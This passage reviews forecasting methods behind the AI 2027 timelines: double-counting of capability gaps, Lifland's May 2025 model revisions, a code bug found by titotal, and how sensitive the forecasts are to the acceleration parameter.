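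Lifland and Jurkovic tried to avoid such overlaps. Their time-horizon gap is supposed to cover longer tasks that still have good feedback, but feedback may also become somewhat harder to get along METR's trend. They shortened the doubling time in that step, partly to exclude difficulties that belong to the feedback gap. Lifland made a similar reduction for engineering complexity. He calculated that handling more code would take six months, then halved the figure because the trend he had used also reflected other ways tasks were getting harder.

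These deductions are guesses, and their correct size is hard to determine. If the deduction made by shortening the doubling time is too small, the forecast counts part of the feedback problem twice, and if it is too large, the forecast leaves part of the problem out. Their model may therefore be double counting, but this has not been shown.

Forecasters can double-count the differences between METR's human participants and top experts, because Lifland's ten-year threshold already allows for them. A forecaster who divided current horizons by five to match top experts but kept the ten-year threshold would add about 10 unnecessary months to the forecast on the steady trend.

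The AI Futures Project's newer model avoids some of these overlaps by defining the horizon differently. It assumes that typical programmers at an AI company set the human times, and its definition of success includes speed and compute requirements. A user can also add a single optional gap on top of the required horizon. A user who raises the required horizon to allow for poor feedback would count it twice by also including it in the gap.

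### Larger sources of error

Other modelling choices have moved AI 2027's dates by as much as correcting for settings would, and some have moved them much further. In May 2025, Lifland revised both models and estimated the effect of each change with 5,000 simulations. The estimates do not add up exactly to the totals because they are accurate only to within a month or two, and because the totals include a small change to software's initial share of AI progress that the table leaves out.

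| Change to the model | Time-horizon model | RE-Bench and gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns in software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Chance of accelerating growth rises with the horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's initial share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
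| New schedule for growth in computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the rate of acceleration | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

Lifland's largest change was to assume that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress. Research effort combines labour with compute, so extra AI labour does not speed up progress as easily as in the first version.

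Comparing these figures with the delay formula requires one adjustment, because the model assumes that AI speeds up research before the milestone arrives. At Lifland's median estimates, AI multiplies the pace of software progress by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. If software accounts for half of all progress and the other half is unaffected, the overall pace rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times normal. With the method Lifland intended for the values in between, the share of the original wait that remains is

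1 − ln(4.75/1.05) / ln(3.75/0.05) ≈ 0.65

Lifland's 20-fold conversion therefore costs about 13 calendar months on the steady trend instead of 19, the same as his revision for diminishing returns.

Because of a bug, the published code did not calculate those values as intended. titotal found the bug after noticing that the model, run backwards, implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years, which made no sense. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied software progress by 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the amounts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and add 1 back, which gives 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the model's median by nine months.

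The correction, the May revisions and some smaller fixes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and his colleagues call this change substantial but normal for a young field, and they think an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal advises people to choose plans that still work if any such forecast turns out badly wrong. The project agrees but thinks such plans should also allow for AI arriving soon.

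titotal's objection to the RE-Bench part of the other model is more damaging for anyone trying to trace the effect of settings. The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges for the saturation date, so the fitted curve influenced the result only through their judgement. Changing the number of attempts or hours behind the RE-Bench scores would not have moved the forecast unless the forecasters had also changed their minds. titotal argued that this part of the model had no purpose. The AI Futures Project largely agreed, blamed a lack of time, and left RE-Bench out of its next model.

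The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did, largely because it assumed smaller speedups from AI before that point. If benchmark results double every 4.5 months, correcting for the settings would have to change those results by a factor of about 250 to delay the forecast by even three years.

The rate of acceleration matters even more. Changing it can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, as Thomas Kwa notes in METR's list of limitations. In the newer model, it is called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It plays the same role as r in the earlier formula, but uses computing power and better training methods, instead of months, to measure the effort each doubling takes. Lifland's median for it is 0.92. When he compared the difficulty of doublings at different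 task lengths, his intuitions implied 0.93 from hours to weeks and 0.7 from weeks to years.

This sensitivity is a reason to look for forecasts that depend less on the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Its author objects to the larger model's extreme sensitivity to the time horizon and suggests that the horizon may be too poorly defined to determine the growth factor.

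In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the date in the AI 2027 scenario was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. It did not come from either of the two April 2025 models. The team finished the timelines forecast later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and used it mainly to explain their reasoning. A different correction for settings could therefore have changed the models' medians without moving the story from 2027.
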